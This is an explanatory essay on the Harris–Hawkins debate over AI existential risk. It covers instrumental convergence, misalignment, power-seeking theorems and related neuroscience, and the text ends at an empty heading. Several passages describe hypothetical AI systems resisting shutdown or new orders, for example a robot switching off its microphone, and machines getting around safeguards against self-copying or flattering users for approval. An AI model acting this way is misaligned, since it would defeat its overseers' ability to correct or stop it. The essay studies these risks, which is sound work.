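# Sam Harris and Jeff Hawkins on whether intelligent machines pose an existential risk

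## The 2021 conversation and what each man claimed

On 9 July 2021, the writer and podcast host Sam Harris published a long conversation about the brain with the inventor and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins as episode 255 of his podcast *Making Sense*, titled "The Future of Intelligence". In it, they disagreed about whether intelligent machines could threaten humanity's survival. Hawkins held that intelligence is a model of the world with no wants of its own, so a machine with only intelligence would never turn on people. Harris held that a mind far more capable than ours, with goals even slightly different from ours, would become a danger however it was built.

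An existential risk, in this debate, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A war or an economic collapse that ruined millions of lives but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify, and much of the argument between the two men concerns this difference between a very bad outcome and a final one. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published by Brookings, cites a 2014 warning about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, and a later one-sentence statement in which hundreds of prominent people ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most such warnings concern superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also assume that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to make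 an AI system's goals and conduct match what people want.

### The two men

Hawkins took a degree in electrical engineering at Cornell in 1979 and made his name in handheld computers. He co-founded Palm and Handspring, and designed the PalmPilot organiser and the Treo, an early smartphone. His interest in the brain predates both companies. He told Tales from the Synapse, a neuroscience podcast, that it began with a 1979 *Scientific American* article by Francis Crick. In 2002 he founded a neuroscience institute, now at Berkeley, and in 2005 the research company Numenta, which tries to work out how the brain's cortex learns and to build machines on the same principles. His conversation with Harris followed the publication of his second book on the subject, *A Thousand Brains* (2021). Hawkins thinks the real danger comes from human rather than machine intelligence, and the book has a chapter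 on each, "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence" and, two chapters later, "The Existential Risks of Human Intelligence".

Harris has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, according to his biography on Making Sense (2025), and is best known for books on religion, morality and free will. He gave a TED talk on the dangers of AI in 2016. He had also interviewed three of the people most responsible for the case that superintelligence could be fatal: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Russell, and the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Harris had therefore studied the argument and worked out a position before the conversation, but he did not build AI himself, a point Hawkins would raise.

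### What Hawkins means by intelligence

Hawkins's optimism about machines follows from his account of the brain, which he divides in two. He regards the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up about 70 per cent of the human brain's volume, as the organ of intelligence. He calls the rest the old brain and attributes to it hunger, fear, sex, aggression and the wish to live.

The Thousand Brains Theory, Hawkins and his colleagues' account of the neocortex, starts from a proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. Different regions of the neocortex do different jobs, such as vision and language, yet their circuitry looks much the same. Mountcastle inferred that evolution had enlarged the human neocortex by repeatedly copying one basic unit, the cortical column. Each column is roughly the size of a grain of rice, and Hawkins estimates that a human has about 150,000 of them.

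In Hawkins's theory, each column learns models of whole objects by itself. When a fingertip moves over a coffee cup, the column that serves that patch of skin receives only a little information at a time, such as a curve or an edge. But it also tracks the fingertip's location relative to the cup, and it stores each sensation with its location. Hawkins calls the system of locations a reference frame. Once the column has filled one in, it can predict what the finger will feel at the next spot, and it corrects the model when the prediction fails. In an interview a month after the Harris episode, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), he said that people learn a new house, a phone app or an abstract idea the same way, by moving through it in some sense.

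Thousands of columns model the same cup at once, using touch and sight, so the brain needs a way to settle on one answer. Long-range connections between the columns bring their results into agreement, a process Hawkins calls voting. He thinks people are conscious only of the outcome of the vote, which would explain why a water bottle seems to stay put even though a person's eyes jump about three times a second and deliver entirely new input each time.

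For Hawkins, intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and a richer model makes a creature or machine smarter. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he worries about parts of this theory. He considers it uncontroversial that the brain is some kind of distributed modelling system, but he could imagine being wrong that every cortical column models independently. His argument about risk does not obviously depend on that detail, but it does depend on the distinction between the neocortex and the old brain, which he did not express any doubt about.

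Harris defines intelligence differently, as the flexible pursuit of goals across changing and unfamiliar conditions. Under Hawkins's definition, a system could be extremely intelligent and never do anything. A system without goals would hardly be intelligent under Harris's, and the important question for him is which goals a system has and how well they fit ours. The definitions can't settle the dispute, because someone who builds a pure model of the world and then attaches goals to it has made something that meets both.

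### The exchange

Most of the free recording is about the brain. When the conversation turned to AI, Harris began by summarising why Hawkins was so untroubled. Hawkins's reasoning, as Harris put it, was that machines will be given the equivalent of a neocortex but none of the old brain's drives, so they will lack the things people fear in an intelligent rival.

Hawkins answered that intelligence is like a map, a comparison he has used ever since. A general can use a map to plan an invasion and a doctor can use the same one to reach a village, but the map has no goals of its own. He argued that a machine that had learned an excellent model of the world could likewise answer questions and help with plans without caring whether anybody switched it off. He told Fridman that evolution put the wish to go on living into animals, and gave the example of the hummingbird in his garden, which looks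 after its young without being clever.

Harris replied that Hawkins was too anthropomorphic in one way and not anthropomorphic enough in another. Both criticisms can be true, because someone can rely too heavily on the human brain as a model for every mind that engineers might build and still separate thinking from wanting too sharply within that brain.

Harris and Hawkins then turned from machines to people for a while, and argued over how far human reason and emotion can be separated and whether believing something already involves a kind of feeling. The topic list Making Sense published with the episode follows the same order, from AI risk and the alignment problem to "the distinction between reason and emotion", then the "illusory truth effect" (people's tendency to believe a statement more readily after hearing it repeated), and finally "bad outcomes vs existential risk".

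When he returned to the danger from machines, Harris argued that the range of possible minds is vast and that humanity might get only one attempt at building a superintelligent one safely. His thinking is close to what Bostrom calls "orthogonality", the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, though Harris never uses the word in the free part. Hawkins stopped Harris over his use of the word "intuition".

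### After the free recording ends

The free recording ends after 58 minutes, just as Hawkins begins his reply, and the rest is for subscribers. In a thread titled *The Future of Intelligence*, members of Numenta's online forum complained that the recording cut out at the moment the two men had found something to disagree about. The only public accounts of the rest come from a listener and from Hawkins.

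The listener wrote an undated blog post, *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, which is less reassuring than its title. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability.) In the blogger's account, Harris "pounded away", arguing that machines will think many times faster than people, until even their makers cannot follow what is going on inside them. He said such complexity must create countless ways to blunder into grave danger despite everyone's best efforts. Hawkins accepted that there was a risk but denied that it was existential. The blogger quotes him as saying that people who fear otherwise "don't understand what intelligence is" and reports that he thought they confused it with the way humans have treated animals and each other. Hawkins expected an intelligent machine to be much more like a smart computer. He said engineers could put bad things into it,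 as they could build bad cars, "but we don't do that". He added that he worried about the matter a lot and did not want to do something stupid.

The blogger objected that "we don't do that" describes a norm, which lasts only as long as people keep to it. The objection is fair, because if safety depends on what builders choose to put into their machines, it depends on all the builders, including careless and malicious ones. Hawkins does not really dispute this, but he classes it as misuse.

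Hawkins gave his own account of the conversation in an interview that Fridman released on 8 August 2021. Hawkins said that Harris's "intuition" was central to the problem, because Harris was guessing about something unknown, whereas he himself was describing a mechanism he understood and was building. He thought that people who lack that understanding imagine something like a human or an animal, but smarter.

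Fridman, who said he disagreed with both men, also objected. He pointed out that the engineers of Twitter's early recommendation system understood how it worked but could not have foreseen what it would do to societies once millions of people used it. Hawkins replied by distinguishing between what nobody can predict and what cannot happen. The inventor of a computer cannot predict what people will run on it, and some of them will write viruses. But the inventor does know that the computer will never add a register (a small storage slot inside a processor) to itself. In the same way, he said, an artificial neocortex will not spontaneously develop desires. The comparison shows that a builder can rule out certain changes to a machine's structure. It is less help with behaviour, since the viruses in his example run on hardware that has not changed.

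### Where they agree

Harris and Hawkins disagree less than the blog's title suggests. Hawkins expects machines much smarter than people, thinks they could be conscious, and predicts that AI will matter at least as much as computing did in the last century. He told Fridman that "AI is a dangerous technology" and that he was "totally worried" about it. He cited people who use it without understanding the consequences and bad actors who misuse it deliberately.

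Self-replication frightened Hawkins most. He said a virus engineered by a terrorist could wipe out humanity with no intelligence at all, because it copies itself, and he urged people never to build a self-replicating machine, physical or virtual. He thought a factory that could mine its own materials and build more factories was at least a century away. When Fridman suggested that companies would find such systems tempting and profitable, Hawkins said society should regulate them.

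Hawkins also accepts that a useful machine needs more than a neocortex. It needs a body, though the body can be virtual and move around the internet by following links. It also needs goals, and safeguards against dangerous actions. Such a machine will sometimes disobey, as his car does when it brakes to avoid a crash even though he doesn't want it to. He denies only that a machine will develop its own purposes and pursue them with no regard for ours. He assumes that the goals and safeguards people install will be the ones they meant to install, and Harris's worry starts with the possibility that they won't be.

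### What each has said since

Hawkins has not changed his position. After the release of ChatGPT, he gave an interview to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, which Sima published in 2023 in *AI will not destroy humanity*. He named misinformation and warfare as the obvious dangers but saw no direct existential risk, and he referred readers to his book for the reasons. He also thought little of chatbots as a form of intelligence because, in his view, they have learned only the statistics of text.

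Around early 2025, Hawkins made the case again on The Jim Rutt Show, in *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. Clay directs the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit Hawkins set up to turn the theory into working software. He repeated his map analogy, said his team was not imitating the parts of the brain behind fear and aggression and did not want to, and dismissed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as badly overdone. He acknowledged that people can give an artificial neocortex a goal, which it will then work out how to achieve, and that whoever assigns the goal must be careful.

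Hawkins's attitude to the far future is unusual because he cares about the survival of human knowledge at least as much as that of human biology. His interview on *The Trajectory*, a programme about what might come after humanity, is subtitled "Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us". But when Fridman asked whether he would be content for humans to die out so long as machines carried their knowledge on, Hawkins said that he did not want that to happen, only that it would be better than leaving nothing behind.

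Harris has returned to the subject several times with guests who share his alarm. In episode 434, on 16 September 2025, he spoke to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Making Sense lists topics including the alignment problem, deception by language models and "the possibility of AI developing survival instincts". Hawkins had said a machine would lack such instincts unless somebody put them there. In episode 469, on 10 April 2026, Harris spoke to Tristan Harris (no relation), a critic of the technology industry. The notes from Making Sense (2026) focus more on the people building AI than on the nature of machine minds, covering the race between laboratories, technology executives' indifference to the risk of extinction, and the chances of the United States and China agreeing on safety.

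## Arguments from theory: does a machine without drives stay harmless?

Hawkins made his case most fully in print, in chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains*. He argues there that the people who build intelligent machines will fit them with safeguards, much as carmakers fit automatic brakes. He also argues that a machine can use a model of the world to work out how to get something done, but that designers have to make a deliberate effort to get the machine to pursue it.

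Hawkins then turns to what he calls goal misalignment, or the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine pursues a harmful goal and nobody can stop it. He thinks this requires two improbable things at once. The machine must accept its first order and ignore every later one, and he asks why anybody would design it that way. It must also control enough resources to defeat all human efforts to stop it, which he takes to mean most of the world's communications, production and transport. He allows that a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could resort to blackmail. But he says people already take precautions against each other, which is why launching a missile requires several people and no single person or organisation controls the internet.

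### Harris on possible minds and the first attempt

Harris thinks his conclusion needs only three assumptions, which he named in his 2016 TED talk: that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the highest possible intelligence. He did not expect the machines to be malicious. He compared them to people, who don't hate ants and will step over them on the pavement, but wipe them out when they want to put up a building.

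Speed alone would worry Harris. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he estimates that a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of human intellectual work in a week. Hawkins's safeguards depend on people noticing a problem and giving a new order, and Harris doubts that people could negotiate indefinitely with a mind that much faster whose goals differed from theirs. The figure of a million is generous, though, because a single thought may take many circuit operations, and a machine testing how a drug affects a patient has to wait for the patient to respond.

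On the podcast, Harris also claimed that most possible superintelligent minds are not aligned with humans. This alone shows little, because nobody picks a mind at random. Most possible arrangements of aircraft parts won't fly either, but airliners are safe because engineers look for the few that will and test them.

The claim is stronger if designers can't aim that precisely. Yudkowsky told Harris on Making Sense that making a modern AI system is "a little bit more like growing an organism" than writing code line by line. Developers keep the version that behaves well in training, but several different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A machine that aims to help people and one that aims to win their approval will act alike until flattery wins more approval than help does. The "most" in Harris's argument should therefore refer to the goals that remain after training has removed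 the obviously bad ones. Nobody knows how to count those goals, and training may well favour the one the designers intended, so the argument gives a reason for caution but doesn't establish how probable disaster is.

Harris also claims that people must get the first superintelligence right. He said at TED that if a machine can alter itself, they probably have only one chance to get the initial conditions right. In ordinary engineering, by contrast, builders can learn from a bridge that collapses before they build the next one. Hawkins assumes that AI will be like this, and that people can stop making a machine or change its design when it misbehaves. Whether he is right depends partly on how quickly machines go from being easy to correct to being very hard to correct.

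### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the possibility that machines smarter than people would design even smarter ones, faster and faster. Harris takes this possibility seriously, but he also says that the rate of progress doesn't matter in the long run, because any steady progress will eventually produce machines smarter than people.

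Hawkins's theory of intelligence leads him to doubt that a machine could quickly surpass human intelligence. Engineers can give a machine the ability to learn a model of the world, but learning the model takes time, because the machine has to watch natural processes unfold and set up experiments or build observatories. He adds that humans can do so many different things that no machine will surpass them at everything, and that knowledge keeps changing and growing. The last two points don't help him much. A machine could be dangerous without beating people at every craft and language, and growing knowledge is no obstacle to a machine that learns faster than people do.

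Hawkins's point about learning time is better, but it applies to some fields more than others. Researchers in biology and geology have to wait for physical processes in cells and rocks. In mathematics and programming, a machine can check much of its work inside a computer, and much AI research is programming. His argument is therefore weakest for AI research, the field where an intelligence explosion would begin.

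In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Dietterich (2015) rejected the idea that an intelligence explosion would resemble a nuclear chain reaction, with a runaway process starting once enough intelligence was gathered in one place. He thought an explosion would need machines that run experiments, learn from the results, design new machines and give those machines autonomy and resources. People can refuse to allow the handover of resources. His account is closer to Hawkins's than to Harris's because people would have to permit the explosion, but it also means that safety depends on the restraint of everyone who might be tempted to permit it.

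### A shared premise

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and Hawkins's map analogy sound like opposites, but both rest on the premise that intelligence does not fix goals. An invading general and a doctor can use the same map, and a better map doesn't make either of them kinder. Bostrom likewise holds that greater intelligence doesn't make an agent kinder. Neither man thinks a machine will become hostile just by becoming more intelligent.

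So neither Harris nor Hawkins can expect a machine to become good just by understanding more. Some members of Numenta's forum hoped it would, and argued that a machine with a broad enough understanding of the world would see the harm in a bad plan and drop it. But a machine that understands a plan will hurt people will count this against the plan only if its goals include people's welfare.

The dispute is therefore about what happens after somebody gives the machine a goal, and Hawkins grants that a useful machine must have one. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a really smart car would have to be told what matters in driving, and that it would not wake up one day tired of driving and wanting to do something else. His critics worry about what a machine would do so that it could keep driving, and few of them expect it to tire of the task.

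### The coffee robot

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate aims. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Whatever a machine is for, it will usually do better if it stays in operation, keeps its present goal and has more resources. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it stops running. Nate Soares repeated the point to Harris on Making Sense, and added that the robot doesn't need a survival instinct to work this out.

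Suppose, for example, that there is a 30 per cent chance the robot's owner will change the order to tea before it gets back, and that the robot always fetches what it sets out to fetch. If it scores 1 for coffee and 0 for anything else, its expected score is 0.7 if it heeds new orders and 1 if it ignores them, perhaps by switching off its microphone. If it instead scores 1 for bringing whatever the owner now wants, its expected score is 1 if it heeds new orders and 0.7 if it ignores them.

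This answers Hawkins's question about why anybody would design a machine that accepts one order and ignores the rest. Nobody would have to do so deliberately. The designer of the coffee-scored robot wrote nothing about ignoring people and only left them out of the score. But the robot gains no more points by switching off its microphone than the probability of a new order. If switching it off wasted enough time to lose 0.4 points, the robot would score higher by listening. Precautions of the kind Hawkins describes increase that loss, but a more capable machine is likely to find ways around them that lose fewer points.

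Hawkins's two improbable conditions are also connected. If a machine's score gives it a reason to resist new orders, the same score gives it a reason to gather the means to resist. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the danger. But a robot with every reason to take over the world's transport may still be unable to do it.

Hawkins says, in effect, that we would build the robot whose score depends on what its owner now wants. During a Numenta research meeting about Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), he said that he might pursue something aggressively but would agree to stop if asked, and that he found it hard to believe a machine would do otherwise. His colleague Subutai Ahmad pointed out that a machine that obeyed any random person would also be very dangerous. The robot therefore needs a way to distinguish the people it should obey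 from everyone else.

The machine also needs to know what its owner wants, and no sensor measures that. Designers have to score something the machine can detect, such as the owner's words or a rating. A machine scored on whether its owner says she is satisfied can gain from anything that makes her say so. Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an order to stop as evidence that it has got something wrong. The idea is promising, but it works only as well as the machine interprets the evidence.

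### Byrnes's judge

In 2021, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of brain-like AI, published the most detailed reply to chapter 11. He largely accepted Hawkins's picture of the neocortex as a general learning system, agreed that goals are separate from intelligence, and thought machines of this kind might be only decades away. He still concluded that they could cause human extinction by accident.

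Byrnes began with a passage in which Hawkins imagines a conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. When the old brain is hungry, the neocortex calmly reports two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. At the word "tiger" the old brain reacts with alarm, and the plan is dropped. Byrnes turned this into a two-part design in which a model of the world proposes plans and a "judge" scores them. The score is a reward signal that strengthens whatever thought or action came before it. He then asked what code should go into the judge if the machine is to build a colony on Mars, Hawkins's own example of a job for intelligent robots.

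The judge can't be a second intelligent machine, because that machine would need its own motivation, which would raise the same problem. Byrnes therefore assumed the judge would be a fairly simple program. He was open to using a trained network that only recognises patterns, but somebody would still have to choose its training examples.

A simple judge scores plans without understanding them. Suppose the Mars robot needs an oxygen machine, the oxygen machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that nobody has packed. To make progress, the robot must favour ideas that lead to a lubricant, but the judge has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes's solution is for value to spread backwards. The judge starts by scoring the colony as good. When the model shows that an oxygen machine would help, the judge stores that pattern of activity as good too, and so on down to the lubricant. The robot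 ends up with many learned values attached to patterns that the judge can't interpret.

This leaves two ways for the scores to miss what people want. One is "outer misalignment", where the judge's rule is a poor version of the intended goal. Byrnes imagines a machine running a company whose lawyers insist that it be scored on the share price alone. It makes good decisions for a year or two while learning enough to hack the stock exchange, set the price to infinity and deal with anyone who might set it back. Most people would recognize that goal as a bad one, but Byrnes replies that a rule simple enough to write down will usually only approximate what people want, and that pursuing an approximation very hard can produce a quite different result.

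The other is "inner misalignment", where the learned values drift away from how the judge would rate the real consequences if it detected them. Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as the example. *A Thousand Brains* describes approvingly how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Byrnes found it remarkable that Hawkins looked forward to overruling his own built-in drives but saw no difficulty in giving drives to a machine. This is a very good debating point but a weaker prediction, because people overrule their drives only sometimes, and engineers can inspect and retrain a machine in ways that aren't possible with a person.

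Hawkins wants machines never to copy themselves, so Byrnes also considered a safeguard module that detects when the machine's code is being copied and blocks it. The module would be useful early on, while the machine was still clumsy. Later the machine would be far more intelligent than the module and, unlike a car with an automatic brake, would try to get around it if copying itself helped with its goal. The safeguard would last only if the machine were motivated to maintain it, and how to install that motivation is the problem the safeguard was supposed to solve.

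Byrnes did not claim that disaster was certain, and he thinks people sometimes overstate Russell's argument. A machine could seize its own off switch only if it could plan well ahead, know about itself and its surroundings, and reason across many subjects. Safety researchers are trying to build systems that lack one of these abilities, or whose goal is to accept correction. In 2021 Byrnes thought nobody knew how to do this reliably in a brain-like machine. Hawkins came close to conceding this when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a machine would need goals and safeguards, and called how to build them "a very interesting problem". In his book he assumes that engineers will solve it in the ordinary course of their work.

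### The power-seeking theorems

The coffee robot is only one example and may not be typical. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to find out mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They used Markov decision processes, which are simple models with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy earns the largest total reward.

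Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions. Their proof compares each reward function with the others obtained by shuffling its rewards among the states. For example, suppose a machine can either be shut down, which is one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. Four different rewards can be arranged among these states in 24 ways, and shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them. For an agent whose reward depends mostly on its final state, staying on is therefore best in the other 18, or three-quarters of cases, even though the model includes nothing like a wish to live. If staying on led to 99 final states, the share would be 99 in 100.

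The original theorems cover only perfect decision-makers, and no real machine is perfect. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to any system, even an imperfect one, that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes. The result depends on being able to redirect the system from one outcome to another by changing a setting. If staying on allows more outcomes than shutting down, more settings will make the system favour staying on.

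The prediction applies to real AI only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges. Turner himself has argued since 2022 that they often may not, because a reward in training shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. A dog that learned to sit for biscuits may keep sitting when there are none, and it is unlikely to go to great lengths to get more.

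Some philosophers, including David Thorstad, argue that the theorems fall far short of showing that machines would cause a catastrophe. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) asked what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires and keeping later choices open. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) works through a simplified version of Turner's model and argues that the model does not provide good grounds for "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the idea that advanced machines would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe.

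The critics are right about the limits of the mathematics. The model contains no people, so it can't show that a machine would best keep its options open by taking away people's options. It also counts shuffled reward functions, much as Harris counts possible minds, but developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling them. The theorems do establish that avoiding shutdown can be the best policy for a great many goals, even if nobody installs a survival drive. This contradicts Hawkins's claim that such behaviour will appear only if somebody puts it there, at least for machines that plan towards a goal.

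### A model without goals

One possible safeguard is to build a machine that only models the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed this in early 2025 as "Scientist AI", and later that year he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the design produces theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training is meant to reward it for explaining accurately, not for pleasing users or achieving results in the world. Bengio also wants to use it to check actions proposed by other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

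Bengio's proposal is the best current version of Hawkins's idea. Hawkins treats the absence of goals as something that comes with the neocortex. Bengio improves on this by treating it as a property that engineers have to design for and check, because training can produce goals that nobody intended.

Byrnes was once attracted to a similar scheme but became less so, partly because he doubted it would be capable enough. A system that only predicts can give an immediate answer. Harder problems require habits of thought such as breaking the question up and abandoning dead ends, and he suspects that a system learns those habits by being rewarded for thoughts that prove useful. If he is right, thinking through hard problems requires some of the motivation that Bengio wants to leave out.

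The other objection is that people want machines that act. Anyone with a machine that answers questions well can ask it what to do next, have a computer carry out the answer, and ask again. The result is an agent with whatever goal was in the question. Hawkins wants machines that act too, and he points out in his book that robots sent to build on Mars would be useless if they just idled. A model without goals could still be valuable as a check on such machines, but only if their owners agreed to use it and accepted its delays and refusals.

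Byrnes thought that countries and companies would not agree to forgo machines that act unless they had rock-solid proof that such machines would cause a catastrophe. Harris was no more hopeful at TED. He imagined an oracle that behaved exactly as intended, and he still expected it to bring mass unemployment and a scramble between rival powers to own it. He said that companies and governments that believe they are in a race will probably do whatever is easier first.

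## Evidence from neuroscience: can intelligence be separated from motivation?

Hawkins argues that the neocortex models the world while older parts of the brain produce desires, and he expects engineers to copy the neocortex without the older parts. Harris questioned this division on his podcast, Making Sense. He said that reason and emotion can't be neatly separated, and that even accepting or rejecting a plain statement involves something like a feeling. The conversation also touched on Antonio Damasio, a neurologist who studied people with impaired emotions, and Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who thinks the brain has no separate compartment for emotion. Hawkins replied that the division holds in the cortex even if it isn't apparent in a whole person.

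Evidence that people's reasoning is full of feeling can't refute Hawkins's reply, because he expects this from a brain that has both parts. His argument would be much weaker if the neocortex needed a source of motivation to think well, or if it produced motivations of its own.

### Damasio's patients

Damasio worked with people who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired and they made ruinous decisions about money, work and friends. He proposed that healthy people rely on "somatic markers", emotional signals learned from experience that mark an option as good or bad as they consider it.

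His group tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, a $100 deck pays $1,000 and takes back $1,250, while a $50 deck pays $500 and takes back $250, so the $50 decks are the better choice.

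Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, measured how much players sweated before each choice. Healthy players began to sweat more when about to draw from a bad deck, and began to avoid the bad decks, before they could say which were bad. The patients never developed this response. Some of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

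The claim that healthy players' bodies reacted to the bad decks before the players knew which decks were bad has not held up well. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on", were too vague to bring out everything players knew. They had 20 students rate each deck and estimate its payoffs after the first 20 cards and again after every ten cards. At every stage, most of the students could name one of the two decks with the best net results so far, and they named a good deck more reliably than they drew from one.

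The patients' failure may have another explanation. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, of $1,250, so players have to abandon a choice that used to pay. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people, Maia and McClelland report. The sweating is ambiguous too, because players sweated more before choosing from the good decks in a version of the game where those decks had the larger swings.

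Damasio's group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) that their hypothesis had never depended on unconscious knowledge, and that dropping an old habit itself requires an emotional signal to stop. They also acknowledged that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks.

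Neither side disputes that some patients knew the better choice and didn't make it. Harris can fairly cite this as evidence that knowledge alone doesn't produce sensible action. Hawkins can cite it too, because the patients kept their knowledge after losing whatever normally turns knowledge into action. But the damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which belongs largely to the neocortex. This is a difficulty for Hawkins, because he compares the neocortex to a map, and part of it helps connect knowledge with motivation.

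Hawkins's team doesn't treat the prefrontal cortex as special. In a forum thread titled *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a humanities scholar asked whether the team would reproduce that region's role in ethics. Viviane Clay answered that the region runs the same basic algorithm as the rest of the neocortex. She compared the question to asking whether a map has ethics. She said a more advanced version of the team's software should be able to learn a model of ethics, and users would decide what to do with it.

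### Barrett and the construction of emotion

Barrett's objection is more fundamental than Damasio's. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that fear and anger have no dedicated circuits. On her account, the brain continually predicts what the body will need and uses learned concepts to interpret bodily feelings. The cortex helps to produce emotion and regulate the body, so there is no layer of pure thought separate from the feelings.

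Steven Byrnes, whose reply to Hawkins's book centred on the "judge" that scores a machine's plans, has criticised Barrett's view of basic emotions. In his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026), he accepts that English words such as "sadness" don't match inborn circuits one for one, but thinks hardly anybody believes they do. In his view, people can learn the concept of sadness and still be born with the reactions that give it its force. If that is right, Barrett's work counts against dividing the brain into a thinking part and an emotional part, but leaves open a division between what the brain learns and what it has from birth.

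### Does believing involve wanting?

Harris's other examples concerned belief, which he had studied himself. In 2008 he, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen scanned the brains of 14 adults while they judged written statements to be true, false or undecidable. The statements ranged from arithmetic to religion. People took longer to reject a statement than to accept one. When they accepted a statement, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region damaged in Damasio's patients, was more active. When they rejected one, the anterior insula, which also responds to disgusting tastes, was more active. The researchers suggested that judging something true or false draws on more primitive processes of liking and disliking.

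In a second study, in 2009, Harris and colleagues found the same prefrontal difference in both Christians and nonbelievers. The inference from activity in a brain region to a feeling is weaker, because both regions are active in many other kinds of task. People also don't always take longer to say "false". In 1972 the psychologists Herbert Clark and William Chase asked people to check sentences against a picture of a star and a plus sign. People verified true sentences faster than false ones when the sentences were affirmative, but were faster on false ones when the sentences contained "not". The delay seems to depend on how many mental steps the comparison takes.

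The illusory truth effect has a better record. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, and the students' confidence rose only for the statements they had seen before. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that the effect occurs even for statements that contradict what people already know. In 2021 Emma Henderson and colleagues found a much smaller effect a month after the first exposure. The usual explanation is that people find familiar statements easier to process and mistake that ease for truth.

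Hawkins told Harris that a system that only modeled the world would still behave in these ways, and he was probably right. A system that learns from how often things occur will tend to treat a repeated claim as more likely to be true, and it may need an extra step to register that a sentence doesn't fit its model. Neither effect has much to do with goals, since someone could believe every slogan they heard repeated without wanting anything new. At most, Harris's scans suggest that accepting a statement uses some of the same circuits as valuing something, which is very different from having a purpose.

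### The trouble with "old" and "new"

Hawkins's terms come from a tradition that biologists have rejected. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul MacLean began to describe the human brain as three systems, inherited in turn from reptiles, early mammals and later mammals. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) quotes him describing them as "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

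Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticized this picture in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). Reptiles and mammals descend from common ancestors that already had all the main divisions of the brain, and each lineage went on changing those divisions. The mammal brain is therefore not a finished reptile brain with new layers added on top. Other vertebrates have structures related to the human cortex, and the parts Hawkins calls old have been evolving for as long as the rest.

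The neocortex is still distinctive. According to the Carney Institute for Brain Science (2025), it has six layers, while the cortex of reptiles and amphibians has three. Quanta Magazine's *Gene Expression in Neurons Solves a Brain Evolution Puzzle* (2023) reports evidence that it evolved with new types of cell after the mammalian line split from that of reptiles. But *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces its basic wiring and functions back to the first vertebrates. The neocortex therefore seems to be a modified version of a very old structure, with some new types of cell.

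This undermines the conflict Hawkins describes between the old brain and the neocortex, but it doesn't refute him directly, because two parts of a brain can do different jobs whatever their ages. In *A Thousand Brains* he describes "we" as the intelligent model in the neocortex, trapped in a body controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". Byrnes found a contradiction here, because Hawkins also writes that the neocortex's model has no goals or values. A model without goals could not want a better future or resent the old brain.

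### Byrnes's two systems

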